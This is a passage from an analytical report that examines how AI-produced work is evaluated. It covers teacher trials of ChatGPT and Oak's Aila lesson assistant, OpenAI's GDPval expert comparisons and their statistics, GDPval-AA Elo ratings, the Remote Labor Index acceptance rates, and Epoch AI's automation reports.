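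The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in English schools, and the Hg Foundation paid for a much larger test. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports on 259 science teachers from 68 schools who taught pupils aged 11 to 13. For ten weeks in summer 2024, half the schools used ChatGPT to prepare lessons and half avoided generative AI. The trial is now outdated as a test of AI, because the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which ran it, had teachers use the free ChatGPT 3.5.

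Its main question was whether ChatGPT saved teachers time. In the last five weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 31% less than the 81.5 minutes the others spent. The researchers also "found no evidence to suggest that the quality of the lesson resources" differed.

That second finding came from a panel of five science teachers. Roy, Aston and colleagues, in a study plan that is also called *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, set out the procedure:

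1. Teachers send in all their materials for three lessons, and the researchers draw a random sample from each group.
2. Two panel members score each lesson's materials independently, without knowing which group they came from. They give up to five points for each of four criteria: clarity, how far the activities engage pupils and check their understanding, suitability for the class, and the quality and accuracy of the science.
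3. The whole panel discusses the scores and ranks the materials from best to worst.
4. A statistical test compares the two groups' ranks.

The grading was careful. Two independent scores followed by a discussion guard against careless reading, and the panel couldn't favour a group because it didn't know which was which. But the criteria cover only some of what the Shays' Rebellion teacher needed. They include sound content, the right level and a check on understanding, but they don't measure how hard pupils have to think, unless panel members read that into "engage". A lively quiz on the parts of a cell could score well on all four. The panel could therefore have found no difference between two sets of materials that differed clearly on Bloom's taxonomy.

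The sample was also small. The researchers planned to rank 40 lessons, but teachers sent in fewer than hoped. *History with HAL 9000*, a review of the trial by Miller, the director of a school research centre in Bradford, gives the final number as 15 from each group. If lessons prepared without AI were really better, and would beat a ChatGPT group lesson in 60% of pairings, a test with 15 lessons on each side would detect that difference only about one time in six. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, one group's lessons would have to win about four pairings in five. The result therefore makes a very large gap in quality unlikely, but there could still be a moderate one in either direction.

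Teachers chose which lessons to send, and Poet and Aston acknowledge in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the teachers probably sent the ones they were happiest with. If ChatGPT had produced a few poor lessons along with many decent ones, the panel would have been least likely to see the poor ones.

It's also unclear how much of the ranked material came from ChatGPT. Teachers typically used it for about a third of their lessons, and mostly for one or two activities, such as a quiz. If the 15 lessons from that group were typical, ChatGPT had no part in about ten of them, though teachers may have picked lessons that used it. Miller also points out that the panel saw the materials after teachers had checked and adapted them. When the panel questioned the accuracy of the science in three cases, the researchers checked the ChatGPT transcripts and found no inaccuracies.

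The trial therefore tested whether teachers with access to ChatGPT ended up with noticeably worse materials. That is the right question for a head teacher deciding whether to allow it, and the answer is mildly reassuring. Of 69 teachers who answered a final survey, 52% thought their resources were about as good as usual, 26% thought them better and 22% slightly worse. But the trial can't show whether ChatGPT's plans were any good, because it didn't involve grading them.

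People stated the finding more strongly as they repeated it. Roy and colleagues had found no evidence of a difference. Poet and Aston wrote that there was no difference, though they cautioned readers about the sample. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a summary for schools, concluded that teachers could save time "without reducing the quality of their lessons", although the panel had never seen a lesson.

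### An AI grader for AI lessons

Panels of teachers are slow and expensive, so an organization that generates many lessons needs another way to check them. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of free teaching materials in England, has built an AI lesson assistant called Aila and an LLM judge to grade its lessons. In *AI in education*, Clark says the judge can evaluate lessons quickly across many subjects and age groups. Oak compares the judge's scores with teachers' scores and uses the disagreements to improve the judge's instructions.

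The Chartered College of Teaching's *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources* presents a case study on multiple-choice quizzes. A quiz question can be accurate and still useless. For example, a question might ask what Congress could not do under the Articles of Confederation and offer the options "levy taxes", "bake bread" and "fly to the moon". The answer is correct, but a student who learned nothing from the lesson could pick it. If "declare war" replaces one of the silly options, the question will catch students who think Congress had no powers at all, but a judge that checks only for accuracy would pass both versions.

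If an LLM judge agrees more closely with teachers after its instructions are revised, this is good evidence of improvement only if the quizzes used for the comparison weren't also used in the revision. Otherwise the new instructions may just fit those examples. Agreement on quizzes also doesn't show that the judge can assess a whole lesson, including whether the explanation prepares pupils for the task that follows. The judge may also reward polish as well as substance.

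A harder problem is that Oak's curriculum principles guide both the assistant that writes the lessons and the judge that marks them. The judge is useful for catching lessons that depart from those principles. But if the principles leave something out, the lessons will tend to lack it and the judge won't mark them down for it. Teachers who have never seen the principles would be more likely to notice the gap.

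### Aila in primary schools

The same charity has since tested Aila. NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* (October 2026) evaluates an autumn 2025 trial with teachers of children aged seven to 11. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, teachers with Aila spent 24% less time preparing, saving about 49 minutes a week. Independent teachers judged their resources no worse than the other group's.

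This is a second, more recent piece of evidence that AI does not lower quality, but it is weaker than it seems. Teachers in the Aila group used it for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week. Unless the researchers deliberately picked lessons made with Aila, only about one in 14 of the resources they assessed would have involved it. The comparison group could also use any other AI tool, including ChatGPT, so the trial compared Aila with whatever teachers would otherwise have used.

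The time saving is hard to explain. If preparation time were spread evenly across lessons, eliminating it for 7% of them would save 7%, not 24%. Teachers may have used Aila for their most laborious planning, since its main purpose is to build lessons from scratch. But the figures come from teachers' own diaries, and those who knew they were testing a time-saving tool may have recorded less time than they spent.

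In the Education Endowment Foundation's announcement, *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*, the charity's chief executive said two trials had now shown that AI can save time "without harming quality". The evidence supports the narrower claim that giving teachers these tools for occasional use did not make their materials noticeably worse.

Neither trial tested the models available in late 2026. *Oak National Academy*, the UK government's record of Aila, lists GPT-4o as the model behind it, though Oak may have changed the model since. Newer models would probably write more demanding civics lessons than the 2024 models did, particularly if the prompt asked for them. Researchers still use the civics plans as data. *Innovation or Imitation*, a conference paper from April 2026, adds 112 plans from tools made for teachers, such as MagicSchool and Brisk, but it examines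 how the plans use technology rather than how much thinking they require.

### From the plan to the pupils

The best test of a lesson plan is whether pupils learn more from it, and the ChatGPT trial's researchers considered measuring that. They calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on a standard science test. But only about a third of the test would cover what pupils had studied that term, which would shrink the same effect to about 0.07. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, the trial would have needed more than 1,200 schools, and it had 68.

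A test written for the lesson would avoid that dilution. Researchers could randomly assign classes to either the weak plan on Shays' Rebellion or the better one, and a week later ask the students to explain why the uprising mattered. If graders had rated both plans beforehand, the results would also show whether their ratings predict learning. A single lesson can't show how a year of such plans would affect students, but the experiment would test a rubric more directly than asking more graders to apply it.

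Observing lessons is another option. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a trial in English colleges, due to start in February 2027, that will combine ratings of lesson materials with some classroom observation. The trial will mainly test whether a short guide to Copilot saves teachers time, and only a small number of colleges may be invited to take part in interviews, observations or student focus groups. Even a few observed lessons could show what teachers do when a plan includes a discussion but doesn't give them anything to discuss.

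## GDPval: experts choose between AI and human work

For OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, an experienced professional and an AI each produce a deliverable, and another professional judges which is better. The civics study had no teachers' plans for comparison, and most of the legal benchmarks include no lawyers' work. OpenAI has quoted its GDPval scores in several model announcements, so it matters what a win means.

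### How OpenAI built the comparison

Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. The resulting 44 occupations range from lawyers and nurses to film editors and concierges, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and other people reviewed each task at least three times. OpenAI released the prompts and files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the launch scores come from this public subset.

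Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one public task for the sound technician of a touring band. The technician must draw a one-page stage plot, a diagram that shows the crew at each venue where to put the microphones, amplifiers and speakers. The prompt details each musician's needs. For instance, the bass player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, and each needs its own DI box, a device that connects an instrument to the sound system.

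The grader, who works in the same occupation the task is drawn from, sees the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the choice in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the launch results, each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model required 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work for one person at an hour each.

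The grading was only partly blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised AI work could have marked it up or down, and nobody knows which was more common.

### Claude looked better and GPT-5 was more accurate

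Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models at launch. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5, from OpenAI, which published the ranking, scored about 39%. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the ranking is out of date, but the reasons behind it are still useful.

Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, which meant following instructions carefully and getting calculations right. When graders preferred the human's work to Claude's, it was most often because Claude had not fully followed the instructions. For GPT-5, the main reason was bad formatting. GPT-5 came second to Claude even though it had the better record on correctness, as this report uses the word.

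The researchers then tested how much of GPT-5's deficit they could remove with a better prompt. The new prompt told the model to check its work against the instructions, and to convert its pages and slides to images and look at them before submitting. This eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The content checks may have contributed to that gain, but probably not much, since GPT-5 had been losing on formatting.

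Preferring a well-formatted document isn't necessarily a bias, because a document with black squares or text running off the page isn't ready for a client, however good the analysis. But a single preference combines appearance, accuracy and depth, so the win rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

Scores for individual occupations warrant more caution than the overall score. Each model's score for lawyers comes from 45 comparisons, but these cover only five public tasks, so one unusual task could change the score considerably.

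### How often two experts chose the same winner

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader preferred the AI deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same pair of deliverables,

agreement = the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders score 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and 0 if they choose opposite winners. Experts averaged 70.8% on this measure. An automated grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts, which the researchers describe as only 5% below the human figure.

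These percentages look less impressive when compared with guessing. If both graders tossed a coin to pick the winner and never called a tie, they would agree half the time. If they chose at random among all three verdicts, each of the nine combinations below would be equally likely.

| | Second grader: human better | Second grader: tie | Second grader: AI better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First grader: human better** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
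| **First grader: tie** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **First grader: AI better** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The nine scores add up to 5, so the average is 5/9, or about 56%. Random graders would therefore score between 50% and 56%, depending on how they used ties. The experts beat that by 15 to 21 percentage points, and the automated grader by 10 to 16. This makes the five-point gap between them between a quarter and a third of the experts' margin over chance.

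Correcting the experts' agreement rate for chance, as kappa does, gives a value between 0.34 and 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because they considered it less suited to ordered verdicts with a tie in the middle. However, weighted versions of kappa are designed for ordered verdicts, and reporting one would have made GDPval easier to compare with other studies.

The researchers found that graders agreed most about the weaker models, and suggested that those models' work was easier to tell from a professional's. That is likely true, but chance agreement also rises when one verdict dominates, as it did for the two graders who accepted most memos. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, had a win rate of 12.5%. Two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 78% of comparisons.

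The overall win rates are still of some use. When ties are rare, 71% agreement means two experts pick opposite winners in nearly three comparisons out of ten. Averaging over almost 2,000 comparisons removes much of that noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of tastes the experts share.

The automated grader agreed with experts least often on work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that language models favour their own writing, a known problem with LLM judges. They marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable because the grader had no internet access and struggled with some software and audio. They still recommend using human experts for grading.

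### Scores rose, and so did ties

OpenAI's figures roughly doubled in seven months.

| Results published | Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | – |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | – |
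| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | – |

A table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* separates wins from ties for GPT-5 and both versions of GPT-5.2. The share of wins or ties rose by 32 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, but clear wins account for only 14 of those points. The other 18 came from ties, which rose from about 3% of comparisons to 21%. Graders should find more pairs too close to call as models approach the human standard, so a rise in ties is a kind of progress. OpenAI may also have changed how it asked graders about ties, but its announcement doesn't discuss this.

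The table's third measure, which did not allow graders to call a tie, is probably the best of the three for comparing models over time. GPT-5 scored 37.1% on it and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 61.0%. That is still a large improvement, and graders preferred GPT-5.2 Thinking's work to the human's more often than not.

When ties are counted with wins, however, the point of equality is above 50%. Suppose two equally good professionals did the same tasks and graders called a tie 21% of the time, as they did for GPT-5.2. Each professional would win 39.5% of the comparisons, so each would "win or tie" 60.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues nevertheless used a 50% parity line for wins and ties on a 2026 conference poster, where their top model reached roughly 74%. That model was well past equality even after allowing for ties, but a model at 55% with many ties would have appeared to be ahead of the humans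 when it was behind.

The announcements mostly kept to what the numbers supported. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals at well-specified knowledge work tasks". This is fair in the sense that the model won more comparisons (49.8%) than it lost (29.1%). But a reader could easily take it to mean that the model did better in most comparisons, when it won slightly less than half. The same announcement also used the more exact phrase "beats or ties".

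In March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* accurately described the model as "matching or exceeding industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons". In April, the main text of *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) said more briefly that the model "scores 84.9%" on GDPval. Only the tables explain that this figure counts both wins and ties. Someone who knows GDPval as a contest between AI and professionals would probably think the model won 84.9% of comparisons.

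Journalists had trouble with the distinction between wins and ties from the beginning. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described the win rate in OpenAI's launch chart as how often the AI "did better than an industry expert", which leaves out the ties. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* split GPT-5.4's 83.0% into 70.8% wins and 69.2% ties, which add up to 140%. If the win figure is right, the ties were about 12%. Even Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half the tasks" right after giving 47.6% as the best result. The two statements conflict unless they counted tasks differently.

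The rise also reflects changes in tools and settings, not just better models. GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 had lacked, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning-effort setting than GPT-5.2. Customers who get the same tools still benefit from them, but the scores compare whole products rather than models alone.

By July, OpenAI was giving the most prominence to other tests. Willison (2026) writes in *GPT-5.6* that the company's biggest benchmark claim for that model was about Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields.

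### GDPval without the human experts

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. Language models do the grading, and they compare AI deliverables with each other instead of with a professional's. Artificial Analysis then combines the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the single-number scores used in chess. In the usual Elo system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, with each tie counting as half a win.

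The method has changed twice. At first, one model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged every pair, and GPT-5.2 led with 1,428 points, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a panel of three models and reset the scale so that the human experts' work scored roughly 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points. The panel has one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each comparison goes to one of them.

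Ratings from different versions therefore can't be compared. Doroshenko listed Claude Opus 4.7 at about 1,753 in an April newsletter, and in late November Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 1,866. The 113-point difference isn't a valid comparison of the two models, because both the judges and the scale had changed in between. The current top three are also too close to rank. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1,857 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,856, with a margin of error of about 26 points on each rating.

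A single rating can conceal that one part of the work improved while another got worse. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale, that gap means judges would prefer Astra's work only about 44% of the time. But Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, the company's harder test of office work, which rates analysis and presentation separately. Astra's analysis had improved on that test, but its presentation had got worse.

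If the same thing happened on GDPval-AA, judges may have marked Astra down mainly for how its work looked. Astra may instead have done less work on each task, since it averaged 24 steps to Sol's 45. The GDPval-AA rating can't distinguish these explanations. Artificial Analysis's main index now includes AA-Briefcase but not GDPval-AA.

### What losing a comparison means

Suppose a professional and an AI each draw the band's stage plot. Both plots are correct, but the professional's has clearer icons and is easier to read from across a stage. The grader prefers it, so the AI loses, even though any venue could set up the stage from the AI's plot. Winning or losing the comparison therefore doesn't show whether work is adequate.

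Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI collected some evidence on how often losing work was still usable. They took a sample of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to human work and asked other experts in the same occupations how bad the deliverables were.

| Second expert's rating | Meaning | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis | 3% |
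| Bad | Not fit for use | 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's work was stronger | 48% |
| Model better | The second expert disagreed and preferred the AI's work | 23% |

In about 71% of the ratings of these losing deliverables, the second expert considered the work usable or even better than the human's. If the sample is typical, about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unusable (29% of the 61% that lost) and 82% were usable, far more than one might infer from its 39% win rate.

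The reversed verdicts are better evidence about the graders than about GPT-5, so they can't simply be added to its score. If 23% of its losses were counted as wins, its win rate would rise from 39% to about 53%. But the researchers had only the losses re-graded. Two experts disagree so often that a second reading of the wins would have reversed some of those too.

The figure of 82% is probably too high, because it counts every win and tie as usable, which nobody checked, and because the ratings were defined leniently. The researchers' examples of bad work were rambling nonsense and irrelevant or incoherent answers, while their example of acceptable but subpar work was an answer that "lacked helpful detail compared to the human". But a missing detail can be important. Astra's advice to Anna left out the August deadline, yet it was coherent and relevant, so a grader could reasonably have rated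 it acceptable. Work that is correct but too shallow to rely on may therefore make up a good part of that 48%.

### How much time the AI saves

The difference between losing and being unusable has a large effect on OpenAI's estimate of the time that AI could save. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional if the comparison includes only the time each takes to produce a deliverable. But someone has to check the work and redo it if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore calculated

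expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

where *w* is the model's win rate. The professional tries the model once, reviews what it produces, and does the whole job by hand if the result falls short. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, by the experts' own estimates, and graders took 109 minutes to assess one. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%.

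4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The job takes the professional about 360 minutes instead of 404, a speedup of 1.12 times. The cost improvement is similar, at 1.18 times.

The calculation implies that the professional throws away every deliverable that loses to a human's, including those that experts considered perfectly usable. Few offices would do that. A manager with a usable memo on the desk would not normally spend another seven hours writing a slightly better one. If professionals redo only the 18% that are unusable, the sum becomes

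4.5 + 109 + 0.18 × 404 ≈ 186 minutes

The gain is now about 2.2 times. Nothing about the model has changed, only the standard its work has to meet.

That second figure is rough because it relies on the 82% discussed above, which depends on the same lenient definitions and assumes that all wins and ties were usable. If one in ten of them was unusable, the gain would drop to about 2.0. The first figure probably includes ties too. Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as how often the AI deliverable is better, but their 39.0% almost matches the 38.8% that OpenAI later gave for GPT-5's wins and ties together. With clear wins alone, the 1.12 would shrink to 1.08.

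The times are uncertain too. The researchers' summary of the public tasks gives an average of 9.5 hours, not 404 minutes, which would make the two gains about 1.2 and 2.7. Both calculations also use averages over all tasks, although models did worst on the longest ones. If the unusable work is mostly on long tasks, redoing it takes longer than the average. However, a professional could often save time by repairing a weak draft instead of starting again.

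Review limits how much time any model can save. Even with a perfect model, a professional would still spend 109 minutes checking the output, so the work could go at most about 3.6 times faster. On these figures, a model's output has to be good enough at least 28% of the time to save any time. GPT-4o's output was good enough 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the professionals down.

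Review time matters just as much for newer models. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 produced its GDPval work at more than 11 times the speed of professionals and less than 1% of the cost, and added that this suggested it could help "when paired with human oversight". Those ratios exclude the oversight. If human and review times were the same as before, the formula with GPT-5.2's 70.9% of wins or ties would give a speed gain of about 1.5 times, which is useful but far below 11. This calculation counts only wins and ties as successes, a stricter standard than most offices would apply.

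The researchers acknowledge that the formula also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of all its work. On the "usable" standard, GPT-5 would save a little over $200 per task. If reviewers missed every catastrophic deliverable, those savings would disappear once the average loss from each reached about $12,000. Reviewers should catch most of them, since mistakes like recommending fraud are hard to overlook. But a hurried reviewer will not always spend 109 minutes checking the work, and a wrong diagnosis or a bad tax filing can easily cost more than $12,000.

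### Prompts that leave more to work out

GDPval's prompts give the worker nearly all the details. The prompt for the stage plot task even includes the instruction to number the speakers counterclockwise from stage right. Expert graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified, in line with what they would expect at work, but a band's manager might well ask only for a stage plot and leave the technician to find out the rest.

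Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by shortening the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions might leave out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these prompts when experts graded its work, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

The researchers used an earlier version of the public tasks for this experiment, so its win rates can't be compared with the 39%. They also compared GPT-5 with itself and did not report how much the same vague instructions would have hurt professionals' work. Some of the omitted information may have been impossible to infer, in which case a professional would have had to guess too, or ask someone. The result still suggests that GDPval scores overstate how well a model will do with brief or careless instructions. Newer models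 are probably better at this than GPT-5, but the headline scores don't measure it.

GDPval also excludes work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. In such work, a professional's main contribution may be finding out what the client needs, which a detailed prompt already states. This limits what the test can show about depth, because the more relevant issues a prompt lists, the fewer are left for the worker to notice.

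### When the human work is poor too

For each task, GDPval compares AI work with one human deliverable, made by the expert who wrote the task, so the comparison is only as demanding as that deliverable is good. The expert had an advantage, having written the instructions with a particular result in mind, but experienced people sometimes do mediocre work. In METR's study, software maintainers accepted only 68% of human fixes that their own projects had already merged.

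Patwardhan and colleagues concede that their cost calculation does not account for undesirable human work. The re-grading of GPT-5's losses has the same gap, because experts did not apply its four ratings to the professionals' deliverables. If they had, and had found 18% unfit for use, GPT-5 would have been about as reliable as the professionals on that standard, even though it lost most of the comparisons. If they had found only 2% unfit, hiring the professional would have been much safer. Everything OpenAI published at launch is consistent with either result.

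Poor human work also makes high scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.5's 84.9% could mean that it usually produces excellent work or that it usually avoids the mistakes a busy professional makes, and some of its wins could be over work that no client would have accepted. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that GDPval has no upper limit, because OpenAI can replace the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. This would keep the test useful for ranking models, but the scores would no longer show how AI compares with professionals, and they would be even less useful for judging whether a deliverable is good enough.

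OpenAI could fix much of this with little extra work by asking each grader one more question. Graders already spend over an hour reading both deliverables, so they could also say whether they would send each one to the client. Graders for the Remote Labor Index answer a similar question about freelance projects. OpenAI could also add a second professional's work to some of the comparisons without telling the graders. How often one professional wins or ties against another would show what score a model needs to equal a professional, and the extra question would show how often the professionals' work falls short.

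## Work judged by whether a client or employer would accept it

GDPval's graders judged which of two deliverables was better, but not whether a client would accept either. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Its graders decide whether a client would accept the work, and its main result is the acceptance rate, which it calls the "automation rate".

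### Freelance projects and a reasonable client

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* as samples of past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The final 240 projects cover 23 categories, including video, architecture, product design and game development. Each comes with a brief, any input files and the deliverable a professional made. The professionals reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours on a project, and the median price was $200.

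An AI agent gets the brief and the files and can't ask questions. Graders then compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts: a reasonable client would not accept it, a reasonable client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, or it is better than the professional's. The last two count as acceptance. Up to three graders judge the work, and the majority decides. They were trained to set aside personal taste and to forgive the AI any minor flaw that the professional's work also had.

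The researchers first tried rubrics but gave them up because a deliverable, particularly in design, could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards. A single overall verdict avoids this problem. However, as worded, none of the three verdicts clearly fits work that is somewhat worse than the professional's but that a client would still accept. Such work may be common, since experts put about half of GPT-5's losing GDPval deliverables in a similar category.

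Graders had a soft limit of 20 minutes and took 11.4 minutes on average, compared with over an hour for GDPval. That is little time to judge a project that may have taken a week, but most of the AI's failures were easy to see. Mazeika and colleagues categorized the problems that graders described in roughly 400 evaluations, and a deliverable could have more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
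|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | A web game that works but has unprofessional graphics |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video that lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The short video and the empty file are failures of correctness. Only the game, which works but isn't good enough, clearly resembles Anna's tax advice. Graders can't test an agent's judgement on a video it fails to complete, so the launch results contain less evidence about shallow work than the low acceptance rate might suggest.

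### From six accepted projects to ten

At launch, the best agent, Manus, had an acceptance rate of 2.5%. GPT-5, which had won or tied about 39% of its comparisons on GDPval a month earlier, had a rate of 1.7%. Developers have since replaced all the models tested, so these rates are out of date.

*Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026), an article in a magazine for human resources managers, gives the newest figure. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.6, using a platform called CoWork, led the benchmark's live leaderboard with 4.17%. Much stronger models have come out since, so this figure is a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of 2026.

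If both percentages are shares of all 240 projects, Manus had six accepted and Opus 4.6 had ten. The acceptance rate rose by two-thirds, but this is weak evidence of any progress, because a difference of four projects could easily be luck and Opus also had different software around it.

The acceptance rate also counts a cheap logo the same as an expensive building design. When each project is valued at what the professional charged for it, Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Its accepted projects were evidently cheaper than average. Across all the agents, the successes were mostly jobs such as separating vocals from a backing track, making sound effects for a retro video game, designing adverts and coding interactive charts.

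Neither percentage measures the share of remote work that AI can do. The benchmark leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which are probably hard for AI. But the researchers also left out content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. Including these categories would have raised the score, perhaps by a lot.

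Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI who worked on the index, told Dunham that the main problem was reliability, because agents can complete parts of a project but rarely the whole. Her example was a window design that looks attractive but has the wrong dimensions, so nobody would pay for it.

### What 94.4% agreement can show

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a deliverable, and they describe the process as highly reliable. But graders who reject nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. If two graders each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random, they would agree on

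0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 95.1%

On that assumption, the real graders did slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of about −0.15.

The assumption can't be quite right, though. The 2.5% is the best agent's rate after the majority vote and an audit, and individual graders must have accepted more. If two graders disagree on 5.6% of deliverables, exactly one of them accepted each of those, so they accepted an average of 2.8% each, before counting any deliverables that both accepted. Kappa depends on how many both accepted.

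| Both graders accept | Each grader accepts | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 |
| 1% | 3.8% | 92.7% | 0.23 |
| 2% | 4.8% | 90.9% | 0.39 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 89.1% | 0.49 |

The six agents' final acceptance rates averaged just under 2%, so the middle rows are the most plausible, and kappa was probably between 0.2 and 0.4. In the 2% row, the two graders would agree on most rejections, but both would accept only about a quarter of the deliverables that at least one of them accepted (2 out of 7.6).

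These calculations assume that 94.4% is the agreement between pairs of graders, which Mazeika and colleagues don't specify where they give the figure. If 94.4% is instead how often all three graders agreed, the kappas in the middle rows would be about 0.1 higher.

The researchers revised the grading instructions and audited the graders until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects. This is a weak check when acceptances are so rare, because two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would have easily passed it. The agreement figure would have been more useful with a kappa or the share of acceptances that a second grader confirmed.

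A lower agreement figure from the same paper is better evidence that graders see the same things. In a separate exercise, graders compared two AI deliverables and said which was closer to being acceptable, or that the two were equally close. They agreed 56.9% of the time, while guessing among the three verdicts would give 33%. They picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Graders couldn't reach this agreement by rejecting everything, because they were comparing the deliverables rather than accepting or rejecting each one.

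The acceptance rate depends more on the researchers' audits than on agreement between graders. The researchers re-examined every deliverable that graders had accepted, which protects against false acceptances. To look for false rejections, two of them evaluated AI work from 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no case where graders had wrongly preferred the professional's version, so the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 5.8%. But if graders had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the work they turned down, the best agent's true acceptance rate would have been about 8%, more than three times the published rate. Even 8% is low, so the general conclusion holds, but the audit is too small to justify reporting the rate to a decimal place.

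Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement between graders to fall as AI work improves, and suggest more experienced graders and longer evaluations. If agreement drops below 94.4% in a later edition, the reason may only be that the work has improved enough for graders to disagree about it, not that the grading has got worse.

### Epoch AI grades attempts at its own jobs

An employer can judge work with more knowledge than a stranger who has to imagine a client. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gave AI agents some of his own regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, though he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

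The Epoch Automation Reports, from October 2026, extend the idea to more of the organisation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each attempted every task once, without human help. They had a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. People graded the work by hand against Epoch's own standards, according to Epoch AI's staff page for the lead researcher, *Kelly Hong*.

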